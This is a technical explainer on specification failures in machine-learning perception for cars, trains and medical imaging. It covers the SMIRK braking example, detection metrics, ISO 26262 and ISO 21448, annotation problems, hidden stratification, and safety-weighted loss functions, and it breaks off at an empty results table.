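# Specification failures in safety-critical machine learning perception systems

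## How learned perception works and how safety engineers reason about it

A perception component is the part of a system that turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". Cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices now commonly use neural networks for this. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants, called parameters, come from a training procedure rather than a programmer. Engineers accept this because hand-written rules do not work for perception. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) observe in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that pedestrians vary too much in appearance for anyone to specify rules that would let a program recognise every one. However, what the network learns can differ from its intended behaviour, which is what its makers and the public want it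 to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

Such differences are often called specification failures. A specification is a statement of what a component must do, including on inputs that nobody has listed individually. It is debatable whether a trained network's mistake is a defect of specification or of something else. The distinction matters in practice because safety standards prescribe different remedies for different kinds of defect. Following the debate takes some knowledge of both machine learning and safety engineering.

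### From a camera image to the brakes

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and described it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. It is a convenient example because they published its code, data and safety documents, so readers can inspect every step. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car. Its success rates therefore do not carry over to real streets.

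The radar first tracks objects ahead of the car, and ordinary code computes how soon the car would hit each one if both kept their present course. When that time falls below four seconds, the software fetches the latest camera image. (At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels about 78 metres in four seconds.) Many other systems instead detect objects in every image and then track them by joining detections from successive images, so missing an object in one image need not matter.

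The network receives an image of 752 by 480 pixels, or about 361,000 pixel values, which pass through 191 layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own parameters, applies a simple function and passes on the result. The early layers extract features from the image, the middle ones combine features at several scales so that the network can detect both near and distant pedestrians, and the last ones produce candidate boxes. SMIRK's detector, a small model from the widely used YOLO family, divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes for each cell, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Several cells usually produce nearly the same box, so a clean-up step keeps one and discards its near-duplicates. SMIRK then drops every box that scores below a threshold of 0.448.

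A surviving box still has to pass two checks. A second network rejects objects that differ too much from the training data, and a set of hand-written rules rejects implausible detections such as flying pedestrians. The software brakes only if the object passes both checks, and it always brakes at full power. The detector typically takes about 22 milliseconds.

### How training sets the parameters

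Training needs images labelled with the correct answers, which here are boxes around each pedestrian. The simulator drew SMIRK's boxes automatically, but people usually draw them for real images. The network starts with arbitrary parameters, so it produces bad boxes at first. A formula called a loss function scores its errors. SMIRK uses a standard loss, binary cross-entropy. If a pedestrian is present and the network gives that a probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, which is about 0.05 when *p* is 0.95 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. In a procedure called gradient descent, the training program then works out which direction to change each of the roughly 7.5 million parameters to lower the loss, and moves all of them a small step that way. SMIRK's developers ran gradient descent on eight images at a time and went through the training images ten times.

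A network can have a low loss on its training images and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold back a test set that plays no part in adjusting the parameters. This separation is easy to undermine. Willers and colleagues note that successive video frames are nearly identical, so splitting a recording at random puts near-copies in both sets. They also note that developers who keep training until the test score is good enough have in effect trained on the test set. Borg and colleagues kept frames from the same sequence together. They also trained the detector on three adult figures from the simulator's catalogue and reserved the child and the construction worker for the final verification data, which engineers from a different company used to examine the finished network.

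People make important choices both before and after training. Before training, SMIRK's developers chose the network's architecture, which is its fixed structure. This also set its capacity, the richness of the functions it can represent, which the number of parameters roughly indicates. They picked the small YOLO variant because its publisher's measurements showed a good balance of speed and accuracy, and they used the software package's loss function unchanged. After training, they used 27,843 validation images to find a threshold that kept false detections to about one per thousand images. This limit on false alarms determined the threshold, which in turn determined how many pedestrians the system missed.

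In industry, these choices may also be split between firms. The fourteen interviews in *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) covered a data annotation company, a supplier of safety software and a carmaker, among others. The person who decides whether a bounding box should include a pedestrian's umbrella may never meet the person who chooses the loss function or the person responsible for the car.

### Scoring a detector

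Engineers judge a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the labelled box. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right, they share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is 20 pixels too far right, the IoU drops to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33. Under a common rule, which SMIRK follows, a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

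Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector found. Take a test with four pedestrians and five predicted boxes, in order of confidence:

| Confidence | IoU | Verdict at IoU 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.82 | right | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | right | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | 0 | wrong | 2/3 | 2/4 |
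| 0.60 | 0.60 | right | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | wrong | 3/5 | 3/4 |

With a threshold of 0.448, the last box disappears, and precision and recall are both 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases precision to 1 but lowers recall to 0.5. Average precision avoids dependence on one threshold by adding up the precision at each newly found pedestrian and dividing by the number of pedestrians. Here that gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 0.69, where the zero is for the pedestrian whom no acceptable box covers at any threshold. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all object classes and, in a common stricter version, also over ten IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95. With an IoU limit of 0.75, only the first box in the table counts as correct, and the same detector's average precision is 0.25.

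These scores do not measure danger. One of SMIRK's "false positives" was a box around a real pedestrian with an IoU of 0.4, and braking for that person would have been correct. Borg and colleagues report that this confused their own team, who asked how a detected pedestrian could ever be a false positive. They count such an image only as a false positive, whereas the more usual convention also counts a missed pedestrian, so recall figures from different projects are not always comparable. On the verification images with objects within 80 metres, SMIRK's detector found the pedestrian 151,976 times, missed 210 and produced 330 false positives. Adding the check for unfamiliar objects cut the false positives to 23 and raised the misses to 2,972. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of each miss and each false positive on the road.

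### From a hazard to a requirement

Safety engineers start by looking for hazards, which are potential sources of harm in the behaviour of the whole vehicle. They estimate how bad and how likely each hazard is, and set a safety goal for those that matter. SMIRK's developers found two hazards. The car could fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it could brake hard without need. Their safety goal covers both by requiring the system to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

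People training a network can't work directly from a safety goal for the whole car, so engineers break the goal down into requirements for each component. SMIRK's perception component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to impact. More detailed requirements specify that it must identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from a worked example in published guidance on machine learning safety, rather than deriving it from a tolerable rate of collisions, and then checked in the simulator that it was adequate.

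That is a weak point in the method, and not only in SMIRK. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies. One gave no more than one collision in a billion hours as a typical top-level requirement. It is hard to derive a miss rate per image from such a requirement. Misses in successive images are not independent, because the next image shows the same person in the same dark coat against the same hedge. If they were independent, a 7% miss rate would produce five misses in a row less than twice in a million tries.

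The V model is the usual picture of the whole process. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes a left arm that runs down through requirements and design to implementation at the bottom, and a right arm that climbs back through verification and validation. Verification checks whether the engineers built the component to its specification, and validation checks whether they built the right thing. The method assumes that each level on the left states fully enough what the level below must do. Some of the practitioners in Habibullah and colleagues' study still work this way. Another practitioner rejected the V model for automated driving because "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements", and preferred to start with rough requirements and refine them through road tests.

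### Two standards for two kinds of trouble

Engineers describe what goes wrong in a system with a vocabulary older than learned perception. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, put that vocabulary into its standard form. A fault is the cause, for instance a memory cell stuck at zero. When the program reads that cell, the fault becomes active and produces an error, which is a wrong value inside the system. If the error spreads to the output, the result is a failure, meaning that the system no longer delivers correct service. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* draws this as a repeating chain, because the failure of one component is a fault for the next. Under the definitions in *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, a failure can occur either because the system departs from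 its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

The car industry divides safety hazards between two standards. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. The malfunctions may come from random hardware faults, which occur unpredictably, or systematic faults, which have a definite cause in design or process. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it, and the rating determines how strict the development process must be. The standard does not cover how well a system performs when it is working properly. The scope of one part, as reproduced by the standards catalogue Genorma, expressly excludes "nominal performance".

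ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is meant to fill that gap. It covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, which are limitations of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken, and its introduction explicitly mentions machine learning. SMIRK provides an example from outside perception. In one simulator test where nothing malfunctioned, a pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The detector found the pedestrian in the first possible image and the brakes came on at once, but the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second.

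The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same feature. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Under ISO 26262, they concluded that unintended activation required only ordinary quality management, because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, they found that perception software could lead to severe injuries if it mistook an unsuitable road for a suitable one.

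### A missed stop sign

ISO 21448 has its own causal chain, which *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a road sign. An automated car approaches a stop sign whose design was absent from the network's training data. The sign is the triggering condition, a circumstance in the world that activates a functional insufficiency in the network, namely its inability to generalise to signs of this kind. The perception component therefore does not detect the stop sign, which is an output insufficiency. The car then drives into the junction, which is the hazardous behaviour. Harm occurs only if someone is in the way and the car is not brought back under control in time.

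The chain can stop at any step. If the network mistakes the new sign for another sign that also requires stopping, its output is wrong but the car still stops. Unlike the stuck memory cell, which develops in one car at some point, the insufficiency is present in every car with that network from the time it leaves the factory. It goes unnoticed until a car encounters such a sign.

The cause of a failure is less clear than the chain suggests. ISO (2022) gives an uncommon road sign that the specification omits as an example of an insufficient specification, and an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle as an example of insufficient performance. The unfamiliar stop sign could be an example of either, depending on what one takes the network's specification to have been. SMIRK's 210 missed pedestrians are similarly hard to classify. The simulated camera delivered its images, the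 processor computed correctly, the parameters were those that training had produced, and the miss rate was far below the 7% that the requirements allowed. Every part worked as built and the network still missed pedestrians, so it is unclear what went wrong and where.

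## What counts as the specification of a learned perception function

Whether SMIRK's 210 missed pedestrians count as a defect depends on what we compare the network with. Discussions of specification failure often confuse four things. The intended behaviour exists largely in people's heads. The written requirements are the sentences and numbers in a project's documents, such as SMIRK's 7% limit on missed pedestrians. The encoded task is what the training images, labels and loss function jointly reward, including the weight given to each kind of error. The learned function is what the trained network computes for every possible image.

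Any two of these can differ, which makes six gaps:

| Gap between | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| intended behaviour and written requirements | wishes that the documents omit or state ambiguously | The documents say "pedestrian", and nobody has decided whether that includes a person on a scooter |
| written requirements and encoded task | requirements that the data, labels or loss do not reflect | The requirement covers children, but all the training images show adults |
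| encoded task and learned function | errors on labelled images, and unforeseen answers on all others | The network misses a person whom the labels mark |
| intended behaviour and encoded task | labels that follow the rules but do not suit the purpose | Annotators mark people on posters as pedestrians, so training rewards the network for detecting them |
| written requirements and learned function | measurable violations of a requirement | The network misses 9% of pedestrians where the documents allow 7% |
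| intended behaviour and learned function | behaviour that nobody wanted, whatever the documents and labels said | The car drives on towards a person in the road |

SMIRK's network met its written requirements, but its output did not match the labels, which marked all 210 people, or what anyone would want from an emergency brake.

The gap between intended behaviour and written requirements is known as the semantic gap, a term from Bergenhem and colleagues (2015), in *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles*. They define it as arising when people's intentions for a system are implicit, ambiguous and more varied than its explicit specification. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, attribute the gap to the complexity of the environment and the system, and to cars now making decisions that used to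 fall to a driver who understood the context. Bergenhem and colleagues recommended adding more levels of refinement to ISO 26262, between the safety goal and the component. This helps only if engineers can write down the last level, and according to a well-known argument, they can't do that for perception.

### The argument that "pedestrian" has no specification

The argument goes back to Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, who worked for the certification company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, develop it further. It has three premises:

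1. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers have completely specified each component's safety requirements, so that they can check every refinement against the level above.
2. Nobody can completely specify a human category such as "pedestrian" with rules, because defining such categories also takes examples.
3. A training set cannot replace the missing specification.

If all three hold, engineers cannot trace a network's behaviour back through its requirements to the hazards, and the standard's method breaks down. Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 would still apply, giving double weight to highly recommended ones. A neural network that detects pedestrians lacks both a specification and an implementation that people can read and understand. If only the specification is missing, about half of the methods still apply. If only the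 readable implementation is missing, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do.

The premise about standards is accurate for ISO 26262 but fits ISO 21448 less well, because ISO 21448 treats an incomplete specification as a hazard to look for. Specifying only the safety requirements, which are a subset of everything a component must do, helps with many components, but the main safety requirement on an emergency brake's perception component is that it recognises pedestrians.

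The premise about "pedestrian" combines two difficulties. The first is where the category ends, for example whether it includes someone pushing a bicycle. A committee could settle most such cases by decree. The second, harder difficulty is that no rule connects the category with pixel values. Burton and Herd describe a pedestrian as an emergent phenomenon from the standpoint of an image made of pixels, meaning that it exists at a different level of description. People can therefore apply the specification "detect every pedestrian" to almost any image, but no program can apply it, or check that it has been met, without already solving the problem of recognising pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki come close to conceding this when they remark that anyone inspecting a pedestrian classifier could spot bad logic without a specification, because everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians.

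### Whether data can be the specification

A common reply is the slogan "data is the new specification", which Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) quote but do not rely on in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. They write that ultra-high reliability is unlikely for machine learning models, partly because specifications are unavailable. People who use the slogan accept that rules cannot define a pedestrian, so the dispute is about the third premise.

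Salay and Czarnecki's main reason for that premise is that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set covers only its own examples and may not represent the rest. Even a representative training set contains few dangerous situations if they are rare, and the world may change after developers collect the data. Training also doesn't count as verification, because it fits the network to the examples, so agreement with them is not independent evidence of correctness.

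In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), of the car supplier DENSO, treat the test data as the requirements specification, which customer and developer agree on at the start. They treat the training data as part of the design, which developers may change as they like to meet the requirements. In their example, 40% of the test images must show fine weather by day, 30% fine weather at night, 20% rain by day and 10% rain at night. The network must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each at night.

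This answers much of the objection, because a required percentage for rainy nights applies to every rainy night, not just to the listed images. However, this coverage comes from the written table. The images make it possible to measure whether the table's requirements are met, but two sets of images could both fit the table even if only one included children. Kuwajima and colleagues also present their scheme as a hypothesis about an ideal process. They note that developers currently collect data first and then divide them, so the training and test images resemble each other whether or not they resemble conditions on the road.

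Burton and Herd take a middle position, calling the chosen datasets an implicit specification and counting unsuitable data as a form of specification insufficiency under ISO 21448. On that view, if the training data lacks a kind of stop sign, the specification has a gap even if the written requirements cover all stop signs.

### Who writes the labels

If data are part of the specification, the people who write annotation guidelines help write it. Engineers describe writing these guidelines as the hardest step to control. In Habibullah and colleagues' seven group interviews, 90% of the 19 participants discussed how to break requirements down. One could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw their boxes, since that depends on how the software uses them. The requirement goes to the developers, who translate it again into requirements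 on data, and the participant said "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Another asked whether covering "pedestrian children" meant having enough sizes of box, enough kinds of surroundings, or enough variety of children. A third wondered whether a detector that finds everyone would be good enough if half its detections were false.

*RE for AI in Practice* reports on 19 interviews with 20 people, held between September 2024 and February 2025. Some annotation guidelines left it unclear whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. SMIRK's developers counted their construction worker as a pedestrian. Annotators may also disagree about what it means to mark only the visible parts of an object. One quality expert thought unambiguous guidelines were impossible because "images are inherently ambiguous", and a data scientist pointed out that guidelines cannot be both concise and complete.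 Teams often revise the rules after annotators run into a gap, so different parts of one dataset may follow different rules.

The written requirements can also become outdated as the network changes. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers. They use the term semantic drift for cases where developers retrain or extend a network without updating the documents, which then no longer match what the system does. One machine learning engineer said the main requirement was that any regression should be "justified by an improvement somewhere else". Such a requirement compares a network with its predecessor but does not specify how well either must perform on the road.

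These studies show that the problems occur, but not how often or how much they harm a finished network. The samples are small and come largely from the Swedish car industry, and the research teams overlap. A further study, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), reports the same numbers of interviews, experts and organisations as *RE for AI in Practice*, so it probably uses the same interviews and adds little independent support.

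### Labels too coarse for the purpose

Medical imaging provides measurements of what the interviewees described. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. The label is the same with or without a drain, even though an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

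A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain, and 80% did. The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

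| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without chest drain | 0.77 |

Among cases with drains, 90% of the network's positive findings were correct, compared with 60% among cases without. This suggests that the network had partly learned to recognise drains, but scans with drains were also more common and had more reliable labels, and both would raise that percentage. Either way, the encoded task differed from the intended behaviour. The network was meant to find people who needed help, but the labels rewarded it equally for finding people who had already received it.

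Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain important subgroups that the labels do not distinguish. They found it in other datasets too. A network for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle ones. There were 38 subtle fractures, so the lower figure reflects only about four misses. In a dataset of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The labels for this disease were poor, with only 60% of cases marked abnormal. The researchers doubted that the lower AUC mattered clinically, because the disease is rarely an urgent finding.

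Labeling the test data more finely reveals only the subgroups someone has thought of. An expert can study the errors, which is how the drains were found, but this depends on the expert noticing a pattern. The researchers also used a clustering program to group the test images by the network's internal features. In the pneumothorax data, it separated a group with many errors, where 17% of the images had drains, from a group with few errors, where 84% did. It found no useful separation in the bone and joint X-rays.

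Checking subgroups has since become an accepted part of evaluation. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes it as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the information needed to define subgroups is often incomplete or absent. Even complete records would not be enough because, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), a breakdown by recorded attributes cannot detect failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal.

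### A safety contract and its blanks

Burton and Herd give a formula, from earlier work by Burton and others, that shows exactly where a specification stays incomplete. Ideally, engineers would prove a contract:

for every input *i*: if *A*(*i*), then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Here *M* is the trained network and *M*(*i*) is its output. *A* stands for the assumptions about the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions the system is designed for, and about the rest of the system, such as the quality of the camera image. *G* is the guarantee that the output must satisfy, for instance that the network locates hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. No realistic network keeps this contract for every input, so Burton and Herd replace it with a probability:

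(sum of *p*(*i*) over all inputs that satisfy both *A* and *G*) / (sum of *p*(*i*) over all inputs that satisfy *A*) ≥ *AC*

The weight *p*(*i*) is the probability of meeting input *i* in the ODD, and *AC* is the acceptance criterion. If society tolerates one failure in a thousand inputs, *AC* is 0.999.

The weights given to each condition can greatly change a network's measured failure rate. Suppose a network fails on 1% of images on fine days, 2% on fine nights, 2% on rainy days and 10% on rainy nights. With Kuwajima and colleagues' proportions of 40, 30, 20 and 10% for these conditions, its failure rate is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.4%. If 85% of the test images come from fine days and 5% from each of the other conditions, the measured rate is 1.55%, which understates the network's failure rate by more than a third.

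*M* is the only term available in full, but it is a list of parameters that nobody can read as a statement about pedestrians. The assumptions *A* are necessarily incomplete. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that anything physically possible can happen on a road, so any division of the world into relevant and irrelevant parts is wrong, although engineers need one to get a finite specification. For example, designers of a motorway system might leave out cyclists because the law bans them there, but a cyclist may turn up anyway. Assumptions that were right at first can also become wrong as roads and traffic change.

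Nobody knows *p* exactly either, and testers usually have to estimate the failure rate from a sample in which every image counts equally. No program can directly check the guarantee *G*, that the network finds every pedestrian it should, so engineers measure properties such as precision, recall and robustness to noise instead, and assume that a network with good values will also satisfy *G*. Which properties matter may become clear only during testing or use. Different groups may even disagree about *AC*, since they accept different risks.

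Another limitation of the formula, as the X-rays illustrate, is that it weights cases by how often they occur and not by how much harm a failure does, so frequent harmless cases can outweigh rare deadly ones. Engineers can prevent this by setting a separate guarantee and acceptance criterion for the dangerous subgroup, but only if they know the subgroup exists.

### Partial specifications and human performance

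Engineers who can't write a complete specification can still write a partial one. Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications for learned components, and would use them in training as well. A simple example is SMIRK's rule against flying pedestrians, which states something true of all pedestrians without defining them. The rule applies to every image, while a set of examples covers only some. But a partial specification can be easy to satisfy, since a network that never detects anyone also satisfies this rule.

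Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base stronger requirements on human perception. If a change to an image does not affect a person's judgement, it should not affect the network's. To test this, they needed a way to measure the change and a limit on how much change people can tolerate. Their measure is 0 when a change is invisible or improves the image, and it approaches 1 as more of the original visual information is lost. They selected eight alterations, including frost, blur, noise, and changes in brightness and contrast, from a checklist of computer vision hazards.

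They then recruited about 2,000 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, with a pattern of visual noise between images, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each alteration, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images and their originals, which gave 80,000 judgements. They sorted the altered images by amount of change and looked for the point where people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, accuracy held up to a change of 0.84, and people's answers stayed consistent up to 0.91.

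Within the first of those limits, a network must be at least as accurate on frosted images as on the originals. Within the second, it must keep its original answer as often as it does for barely altered images. This consistency requirement needs no labels, so engineers can also test it on unannotated images.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close. With added noise, the accuracy of the widely used ResNet-50 fell from 99.5% to 99.1%, whereas changes in contrast reduced another network's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%. The networks date from 2022 or earlier, and their developers had not trained them on the full range of changes that people tolerate, so the result is weak evidence of what networks can achieve now. But it shows that engineers can write a requirement that covers images they have not listed, check it automatically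 and find that a network fails it.

The approach was tested on only one yes-or-no question about still images, and its thresholds do not carry over to other kinds of image. On a second collection with much lower resolution, the accuracy limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The accuracy requirement is also relative, so a network can satisfy it by being right about one third of the original images and one third of the altered ones, as in an example Hu and colleagues give. And a standard based on human ability does not cover conditions in which people fail. One of Habibullah and colleagues' participants wanted a car to do better than a human driver even in situations nobody had predicted, a requirement that such a standard can't include.

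An absolute human standard would at least exclude networks that are equally bad on all images. Railway researchers are considering such a standard for approving driverless trains. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) discusses two candidate measures, drivers' error rate and the distance at which they notice an object on the track. Either would give a perception component a numerical target, if someone has measured the drivers under the same conditions.

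## How the loss function decides which errors matter

A target such as "at least as good as a train driver" influences a network only if meeting it lowers the training loss, and standard losses include no terms for trains, brakes or injuries.

### Every example counts the same

Developers would like a network with the lowest possible average loss over all the images it will meet in use. They do not have those images, so they minimise the average over the *n* training examples instead:

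(1/*n*) × sum over all *i* of ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is an image, *y*ᵢ its label, *f* the network and ℓ the loss on a single example. The method's name is empirical risk minimisation. For a yes-or-no question such as "is there a pedestrian here?", ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which SMIRK uses too. Its full form is:

ℓ = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

The label *y* is 1 if a pedestrian is present and 0 if not, and *p* is the network's probability that one is present. The loss is 2.3 both for an empty patch of road where *p* is 0.9 and for a real pedestrian where *p* is 0.1. The formula therefore weights misses and false alarms equally, and it gives a pedestrian at 10 metres the same weight as one at 80 metres.

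Abrecht and colleagues point out that safety engineers usually define "risk" differently, as exposure (how often a situation arises) multiplied by severity (how much harm it can do). Like Burton and Herd's formula, the training average leaves out severity, though it does reflect exposure, at least if the data are representative. Developers have to add severity themselves, either by multiplying each example's loss by a weight *w*ᵢ or by changing how often severe and harmless examples appear in the data.

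Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 10 are close to the car, and compare two detectors:

| | Distant pedestrians missed | Close pedestrians missed | Share missed | Misses, with close ones counted tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 20 | 0 | 2.0% | 20 |
| Detector B | 10 | 5 | 1.5% | 10 + 50 = 60 |

B has the lower average error although it misses half of the people the car is about to reach. With a weight of 10 on close pedestrians, A is clearly better. The ranking changes at a weight of 2, where both detectors score 20. Every step of gradient descent makes the same kind of trade on a small scale, losing a little accuracy on some examples to gain more on others, although training never compares two finished detectors in this way.

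In practice the imbalance is often worse, because most of an image is background. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes this in a network that generates video of how a traffic scene will develop. When all parts of the picture had equal weight, the background dominated the loss. The network produced high-quality video of routine driving but modelled the behaviour of nearby road users poorly. In a second stage of training, the developers gave extra weight to the regions around them.

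### Focal loss

Object detectors have the same problem with empty locations, and focal loss is the best-known remedy. Its formula is

FL = −*α*(1 − *p*)^*γ* ln *p*

where *p* now stands for the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, *α* is a constant and *γ* is usually 2. The factor (1 − *p*)^*γ* shrinks the loss on examples that the network already gets right. At *p* = 0.9 it is 0.01, and at *p* = 0.1 it is 0.81.

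If the network correctly rejects 100,000 empty locations with 99% confidence but gives 100 pedestrians a probability of only 0.1, the empty locations contribute about 1,005 to the total cross-entropy loss and the pedestrians 230. Training therefore mostly raises the network's confidence in answers that are already right. With the focal factor (leaving out *α*), the empty locations contribute 0.1 and the pedestrians 187.

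Focal loss directs training towards difficult examples, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. A person ten metres ahead fills much of the image and is usually easy to detect. Once the network detects that person with 90% confidence, focal loss cuts that person's contribution to the loss by 99%, while a barely visible person in the distance keeps most of their weight. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar et al., 2024) argues that this limits performance on the rare pedestrians who are in danger.

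### Losses for the position of a box

A detector also has to learn where each box belongs, using a separate loss. A common choice is smooth L1, which is computed from the difference *d* between each number that describes the box, such as its centre or width, and the label. The loss is *d*²/2 when *d* is between −1 and 1, and |*d*| − 1/2 otherwise. It therefore grows linearly rather than quadratically for large errors, which keeps a few badly wrong boxes from dominating training. Other losses score the box as a whole, and the simplest of these is 1 − IoU.

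Neither kind measures how the error affects the car. Suppose the software estimates a pedestrian's distance from the height of the box in the image, and the box is 10% too short but otherwise correct. The IoU is 0.9 at any distance, but the software overestimates the distance by about 11%, which is 1.1 metres for a pedestrian 10 metres away and 5.6 metres for one 50 metres away.

The direction of an error also matters, and IoU does not capture it. Suppose a car four metres long, seen from above, has its rear bumper eight metres ahead. A predicted box of the right size has an IoU of 3/5, or 0.6, whether it is one metre too close or one metre too far away. The box that is too close makes the software brake slightly early, while the one that is too far away makes it overestimate the free road as nine metres instead of eight.

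Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, proposed a measure that separates these cases. They weight every point of the labelled box by

(distance from the car to the box's centre / distance from the car to the point)^*α*

so that covering the near side counts for more than covering the far side. With *α* = 2, and ignoring the width of the vehicle, the box that is too close scores 0.66 and the box that is too far away scores 0.54. A loss built on this measure pushes uncertain boxes towards the car.

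### Attempts to write safety into the loss

Researchers have tried several ways to account for danger in training, from defining a zone on the road to scoring how the whole car drives.

*Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) defines a critical area in front of the car and gives it its own loss and final layers. Cheng started from PIXOR, a network that finds vehicles in laser scans, and used data from KITTI, a public dataset of recorded drives. PIXOR's original loss reaches zero only if the prediction matches the label perfectly, whereas Cheng's is zero once the confidence passes the detection threshold and every number describing the box is within a set tolerance. Cheng allows this tolerance because planning software already keeps a buffer around each object. Cheng also proves how far one must enlarge a box with zero loss to guarantee that it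 contains the labelled vehicle.

The proof covers only the training examples. It also fails if the usual clean-up step discards the box in question, so Cheng replaces that step with one that merges overlapping boxes. On KITTI, this could merge up to 20 boxes for one vehicle and produce a box 60% wider and 30% longer, making a car 1.8 metres wide appear 2.9 metres wide. A preliminary evaluation of the loss found that some conventionally trained networks already had zero loss at the small tolerances chosen. Cheng shows how to connect a loss to a safety requirement but reports no measured gain in safety.

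Lyssenko and colleagues score individual pedestrians instead of zones. They give each person a criticality *κ* between 0 and 1, with two thirds of the score based on time to collision and one third on distance. The time to collision is the earliest moment at which any position the pedestrian could reach overlaps with any position the car could reach, so it is a worst case. They replace the exponent *γ* in the focal loss with *γ* − *κ*. For the most critical pedestrians, this multiplies the loss by 10 if the network is 90% confident, by 2 if it is 50% confident, and by only 1.1 if it is 10% confident.

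Two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, were pre-trained and then trained with the new loss for about four passes through nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. "Critical" pedestrians were those within 20 metres whom the car could reach in under 1.7 seconds.

| Detector and loss | Recall, critical pedestrians | Recall, non-critical pedestrians | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
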